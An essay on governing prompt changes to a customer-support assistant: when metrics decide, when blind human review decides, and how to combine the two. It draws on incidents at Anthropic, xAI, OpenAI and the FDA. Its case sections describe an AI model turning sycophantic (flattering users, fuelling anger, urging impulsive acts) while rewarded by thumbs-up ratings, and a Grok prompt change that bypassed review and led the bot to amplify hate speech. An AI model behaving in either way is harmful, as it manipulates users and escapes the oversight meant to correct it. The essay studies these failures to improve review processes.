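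When a reviewer's standards drift, her early and late judgements are hard to compare. If she first notices on pair 30 that religious consolation bothers her, she may have let it pass on pair 12. Trying to stay consistent can also distort the results. One participant gave an output a bad grade only to match earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad.

Later studies found the same behaviour. Fifteen practitioners in *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) kept making their criteria more precise as they used them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that language models also revised their criteria after seeing outputs. It raises the question of whether such revisions are real improvements or overfitting to the examples they had just seen. For example, a reviewer who has just read three long replies may add a rule about length that matters little in the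 other 37.

The company can separate the two stages. Reviewers first read about 20 other conversations, discuss them and agree on their criteria. They then judge the 40 blind pairs without changing those criteria. The form should have a place to record any serious fault that nobody expected, and the decision rule should specify in advance how to handle it. For example, one reviewer could check all 80 replies again for that fault. Minor new criteria can wait for the next review, when reviewers will apply them to different messages from the ones that prompted them.

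### Fatigue, deference and small samples

Long replies are harder to compare. When Song and colleagues had translators compare passages side by side, they agreed most on the shortest ones. This suggests that mental effort affects judgement, although it doesn't show how fast people tire. Giving each reviewer the pairs in a different order prevents the judgements made when tired from all falling on the same messages. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped shows whether a reviewer is still consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, raters who saw a pair again in reverse order changed their rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale, and never by more than one point.

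Reviewers may also approve whatever they see, especially if they don't understand it. In a pilot session for *Prompting in the Dark*, one participant checked a model's labels on specialised scientific abstracts, agreed with nearly all of them and suggested no changes. The researchers then switched to tweets. One participant is weak evidence, but teams can easily test for this problem by including a few replies with an obvious fault, such as a cheerful joke to a widow. A reviewer who approves them isn't reading carefully or isn't suited to the task.

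A model's explanations can bias reviewers towards its labels. In the main study, only 2 of the 8 people who saw the model's reasons for its labels ended the session with a more accurate prompt, compared with 7 of the 12 who didn't. Those who saw the reasons also agreed more with one another when they later labelled tweets by hand (a kappa of 0.33 against 0.19), which suggests they had adopted some of the model's labels. The evidence is weak, because the groups were small and the 12 included two people who had turned the explanations off. Still, the company loses nothing by hiding any explanation, including the engineer's reasons for the edit, until reviewers have voted.

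A small review will miss many real improvements. If customers would prefer the new version in 65% of cases, a review of 40 pairs has only about a 57% chance of reaching the 26 wins needed for $p<0.05$. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 70 pairs, or more than 150 if customers would prefer the new version in only 60% of cases. A review of 40 pairs is also unlikely to catch rare disasters, so the hard messages need to be chosen carefully.

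Adding reviewers helps less than adding messages, because people who think alike repeat each other's errors. If $\rho$ is the correlation between reviewers' votes on the same pair, $m$ reviewers carry about as much information as

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Dooskin found $\rho=0.54$, which makes 15 practitioners worth about 1.8 independent ones. At the same correlation, three reviewers would be worth about 1.4. GoodUI saw a similar limit when it pooled people's estimates of how much a change would help. Going from one person to five reduced the typical error from 2.8 to 2.3 percentage points, but more people brought no further improvement, and the group stayed too optimistic. This is the reason for including someone from a bereavement charity, who is less likely to share the support team's habits.

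Reading more examples seems to help. In *Prompting in the Dark*, 6 of the 10 people who got 50 labelled tweets per round improved their prompts, compared with 3 of the 10 who got 10 tweets. If three reviewers each spend three minutes on every pair, 40 pairs take six hours of their combined time, and 150 pairs take more than 22. A company can spend that much time on an edit to how it writes to widows, but not on every change of wording.

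### Turning reasons into checks

The reviewers' written reasons can make the next review cheaper. Some describe a fault that code can detect, and others give a model judge something definite to look for:

| Reviewer's reason | Check for future versions | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| "Her husband isn't dead" | The reply about the late order contains no condolence | Code that looks for a list of phrases |
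| "It isn't our place to talk about heaven" | The reply makes no religious claim | A model judge |
| "Still sounds like an advert" | A reply about a death contains no exclamation marks | Code |
| "She won't know what to send us" | The reply names the document and explains how to send it | A model judge |
| "It reads like a form letter" | None yet | People |

Before the company relies on a check, it has to confirm that the check reproduces the reviewers' decisions. It can start with the 80 replies from the review, where the check for religious claims should flag the reply about "a better place" and few of the others. But the company wrote the checks after reading those replies, so it also needs people to label some new ones. It can then add the checks that pass to the regression suite, which will test every later edit to the prompt on the message about the late order, even if the edit's author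 doesn't know about the bereavement review.

Software can also learn criteria from people's choices. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* trained a model on experts' preferences to write a separate rubric for each request. In new pairs of reports, the rubrics matched the experts' preference 65.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 71.4% agreement between two experts. The rubrics therefore captured much, but not all, of what the experts agreed on.

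These checks cover only faults that someone has already noticed and managed to describe. A reply could have no exclamation marks, no mention of heaven and clear instructions about the certificate, and still be cold. If the next edit changes the wording of the condolence, people will have to read the replies again.

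## Which changes should a metric decide, and which should people decide?

Reviewing the bereavement edit took six hours of staff time. If the company made 100 prompt changes a month and reviewed them all this way, it would need 600 hours, or nearly four full-time reviewers. It could use a metric to accept or reject all 100 overnight, but the metric couldn't measure the quality of a condolence. The company therefore needs a rule for whether each change goes to the metric, human review or both.

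### Arguments for numbers, for people and for both

When a metric decides, every edit is tested on the same tickets against the same threshold, whether it comes from the director or an intern, and anyone can rerun the test to check the decision. People are also less reliable than they feel. Dooskin's practitioners did no better than chance at predicting the results of A/B tests. And if each review takes a week, engineers will be tempted to bundle their edits, and then nobody can tell which edit caused a problem.

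The argument for having a person approve every change starts from harms that nobody has thought to measure. A reviewer can notice faults that a test's author did not expect, as METR's maintainers did when they rejected patches that had passed every test. A person can also be held accountable. If the assistant tells a widower that his wife is in a better place, he can reasonably ask who decided to send that, and pointing to a higher score would be a poor answer.

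Requiring a change to pass both a metric and human review can stop more harmful changes, but it also blocks more good ones. Suppose each gate lets through 20% of harmful changes and wrongly blocks 20% of good ones. If their errors are independent, using both lets through 4% of the harmful changes and blocks 36% of the good ones. If both gates miss the same faults, the second one blocks more good changes without stopping any more harmful ones.

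### Claude Code and a metric that was too narrow

Anthropic ran evaluations before adding the length limit to Claude Code's prompt, but they did not detect the damage the limit caused. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A better metric therefore revealed a problem that a narrower one had missed. Reading the prompt would probably not have revealed it, since a request for brevity looks harmless. Reliably detecting a loss of three percentage points would take about 960 tasks if the two prompts produced different results as often as the support prompts did.

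Anthropic's remedy is mostly more measurement. It now runs a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and it keeps testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the agent less capable also get a gradual release and a soak period, a time of limited use before everyone receives them. New software makes prompt changes easier for people to review.

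One of two other faults from the same weeks was a bug in code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The code instead cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent lost its record of why it was doing things. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use, so another gate of the same kind might not have helped. When Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

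The other fault was a decision to make the agent think less by default. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic considered that a good trade. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision. The tests may have been accurate, but they couldn't determine how much intelligence a shorter wait is worth. Usage figures would have been misleading, because most users stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find.

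### Grok and a review that someone bypassed

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI acknowledged that the change circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

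The incident is therefore poor evidence about how well reviewers judge. It shows that a gate has to be compulsory, and the same person could have bypassed an automatic test if the system had allowed it. Besides enforcing review, xAI promised to set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

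Grok failed again in July, for a different reason. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update to other code brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, and that the update was live for 16 hours. According to an explanation posted from the Grok account and quoted by Willison (2025), experiments with the prompt traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. A reviewer could easily approve that line, but in a thread containing hate speech it led Grok to reinforce the hate.

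Another of the three lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Willison couldn't find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company updated by hand. Outsiders who checked the public copy would not have seen it.

A prompt gate should therefore cover the text the model receives, whichever code assembles it. For the support assistant, the release system could compare the fixed parts of the assembled prompt with the last approved version and stop if they differ.

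### GPT-4o and testers who felt something was off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks didn't stop the update.

OpenAI had both kinds of gate. It scored the model on fixed sets of tasks, ran safety evaluations that could block a release, and A/B tested the new version with a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent a long time talking with the model, which OpenAI informally calls a vibe check.

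The scores generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release tests included no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company launched the new version despite the testers' concerns.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that this was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day.

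The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the A/B test also used as one of its measures. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training on the ratings makes the model flatter more, and the test then counts the extra flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release. It has committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and is adding evaluations for sycophancy.

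The new rule would have stopped this update if OpenAI had acted on the testers' unease, but one case can't show how well the rule works in general. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about the ones that turned out well. If testers nearly always find something slightly off, blocking every update they have doubts about would block nearly all updates.

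GPT-4o's update changed the model's weights through training, so not all of this applies to prompt edits, which involve no retraining and can usually be reversed much faster. But an optimiser that chose prompts by customer ratings could also end up favouring flattery. OpenAI also believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem, as with Anthropic's length limit. A company should therefore test the complete version it is about to release, even if every edit in it has already passed.

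### Working combinations

Nous Research's Hermes self-evolution project, in which software revises an AI agent, uses the two gates in sequence. An edit must pass tests before it goes to a person as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for a reviewer's approval. This suits an optimiser that writes many candidates. If it wrote 40 for the support assistant, reviewing them all would take 240 hours, while reviewing only the one selected would take six. However, reviewers never see a good edit that the tests wrongly reject, and they may start approving edits out of habit if every edit they see has perfect test results.

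For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead has people approve a plan for changes in advance. The manufacturer submits this *predetermined change control plan* with the device, and later changes that follow it can be made without another application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the benefits and risks.

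Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the change passes. If the change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and leaves the device as it was. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The guidance gives invented examples:

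| Device | Can pass under the plan | Has to go back to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin of the original device's | A claim that the monitor can predict instability before it starts |
| Software that helps doctors assess skin lesions | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
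| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients, checked by the agreed method | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |

In the monitor example, the retrained model can also predict instability, while its sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same. The manufacturer still can't advertise the prediction, because good scores on the old measures aren't evidence for a new claim, and nobody has agreed how to test this one.

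The FDA also wants each new version tested against both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against the slow decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. The agency reissued its guidance in August 2025, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that most changes to a plan require a new submission. A manufacturer would therefore generally have to file again to lower a pass mark that a change had missed.

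These are recommendations with hypothetical examples, so they don't show how often such plans catch a harmful update. They do offer a practical way to meet the demand for accountability, because a named person can answer for the rule without having to approve every change made under it.

For the support assistant, a manager could approve a plan that lets edits to how the assistant looks up orders go live if they pass the regression suite and raise the score on fresh tickets. People would still decide on any edit that affects the tone of its messages or who qualifies for a refund.

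### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a change has already passed every available test. Having people review it as well is worthwhile if

$$q\,d\,b\,t\,h>R$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the change has a fault the tests missed, and $d$ is the chance that reviewers would catch it. If the change went live, the fault would reach $b$ people a day for $t$ days and do an average harm of $h$ to each. $R$ is the cost of the review, including the value lost when reviewers delay or reject a good change.

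The metric's validity determines $q$. If the tests don't measure what the change is meant to affect, passing them is hardly any evidence, and $q$ is close to the share of all such edits that make things worse. The change's breadth, $b$, is large for a line included in every conversation and small for one that applies only to customs disputes.

Severity is $h$. Reversibility affects $t$, which depends on how quickly someone notices the fault and how quickly the company can undo the change. Anthropic removed the length limit after 4 days, but the memory bug lasted 15 days and the lower thinking default lasted 34 days. Some harm also remains after the company restores the old version, such as money paid to the wrong person or a message someone has already read.

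If reviewers don't have time for every change that passes this test, they should review the ones for which the left side is largest compared with $R$.

Nobody will know these quantities exactly, but rough guesses are enough for a procedure:

1. The author writes down what the change should improve and what it might damage. If the company has no validated measure of the main aim, the change goes to structured human review, and the existing tests serve only as vetoes.
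2. If there is a validated measure, the company tests the complete program against both the incumbent and the frozen baseline. A change that fails goes back to its author.
3. If a change that passes could do serious or lasting harm, or could affect many conversations in ways the tests don't cover, a named person reads a sample of replies and decides. The company then releases an approved change gradually.
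4. Any other change that passes goes live on its score, under a rule that people have approved in advance.
5. If too many changes need review, the less important ones wait. Reviewers don't speed up by skimming.

Reviewers should also examine some of the changes that went live automatically, because this is the only way to learn whether $q$ is low. If they examine 60 and find no hidden faults, the share of these automatic changes with a fault they would notice is probably below 5%.

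### The refund edit and the bereavement edit

The refund rewrite has a good metric, since the payment record shows whether a refund went through. Suppose one in 20 such edits has a fault that the tests miss, and reviewers would catch half of these faults. Without a review, each fault would affect 100 customers before the company fixed it. If correcting the error takes ten minutes per customer, a review would save $0.05\times0.5\times100\times10=25$ minutes on average. The review would take six hours, so the metric should decide.

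The candidate does not yet pass on the metric, because its four-point lead failed the exact test and it did much worse on customs tickets. The engineer should fix the customs problem and test the new version on about 535 tickets, enough to detect a four-point gain reliably. If the new version passes, and its replies still link to the policy and arrive complete, it can go live without a meeting.

A different refund edit, one that changed which customers qualify, might need a person to decide, because a mistake could pay out money that the company can't recover or deny people what they are owed. Under step 3, it would go to a manager even with an excellent score.

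The bereavement edit exits the procedure at step 1. With no measure of tone, its chance of being worse than the old wording may be as high as one in two. Suppose reviewers would catch a worse version 70% of the time, and one bereaved customer writes in each day. Few of them will complain, so a worse version could stay in use for a year. On these figures, review would spare an average of about 128 customers a worse message. Six hours of review is therefore worthwhile if sparing one customer is worth more than about three minutes of staff time, and most companies would surely say it is.

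The tests still have a limited role. If the new version closes an account without a death certificate, it fails, no matter how kind it sounds. Otherwise the reviewers decide. They rejected this edit in the blind review.

### When the score and the reviewers disagree

Suppose a revised refund prompt passes on all 535 tickets, but a support agent notices that it sends customers to a warehouse that closed last year. The agent's objection should override the score, because the score covers only what the tests check, and the address would still be wrong if the prompt passed on more tickets. The engineer corrects the address, adds a check for it and runs the tests again.

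The agent may instead say only that the replies feel wrong, as OpenAI's testers did. That isn't enough to reject the edit, but it is a reason to look further. The company could spend two days having other people blindly compare pairs of replies like the ones that bothered her. If they find a definite fault, the company should reject the edit. If they find nothing, it can release the edit to a small share of customers, provided the edit is narrow and easy to undo.

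If reviewers feel uneasy about a change that will reach everyone and could do serious harm, the change should wait until someone has explained their unease. GPT-4o's update was such a change. Waiting would have delayed some real improvements, but the delay would have mattered much less than the risk to people who ask ChatGPT for personal advice.

Reviewers may also like an edit that lowers the score. If a validated metric shows that fewer customers get their refunds, the company should reject the edit. People reading 40 replies are unlikely to notice a two-point drop, and they can't tell from a polite message whether the money arrived. Reviewers can still challenge the metric, for instance by showing that a stored return date is outdated. The company then corrects the date and scores both versions again. If it ignored the result instead, edits that the staff liked would face an easier test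 than the rest.

When the disagreement can't be settled in time, the current version should normally stay, because a rejected edit can come back later. But if the current version is already doing harm, one authorised person should be able to restore an earlier approved version at once. A newly written fix is riskier because it hasn't passed any gate, so it needs at least a quick run of the regression suite before release and a full review afterwards.
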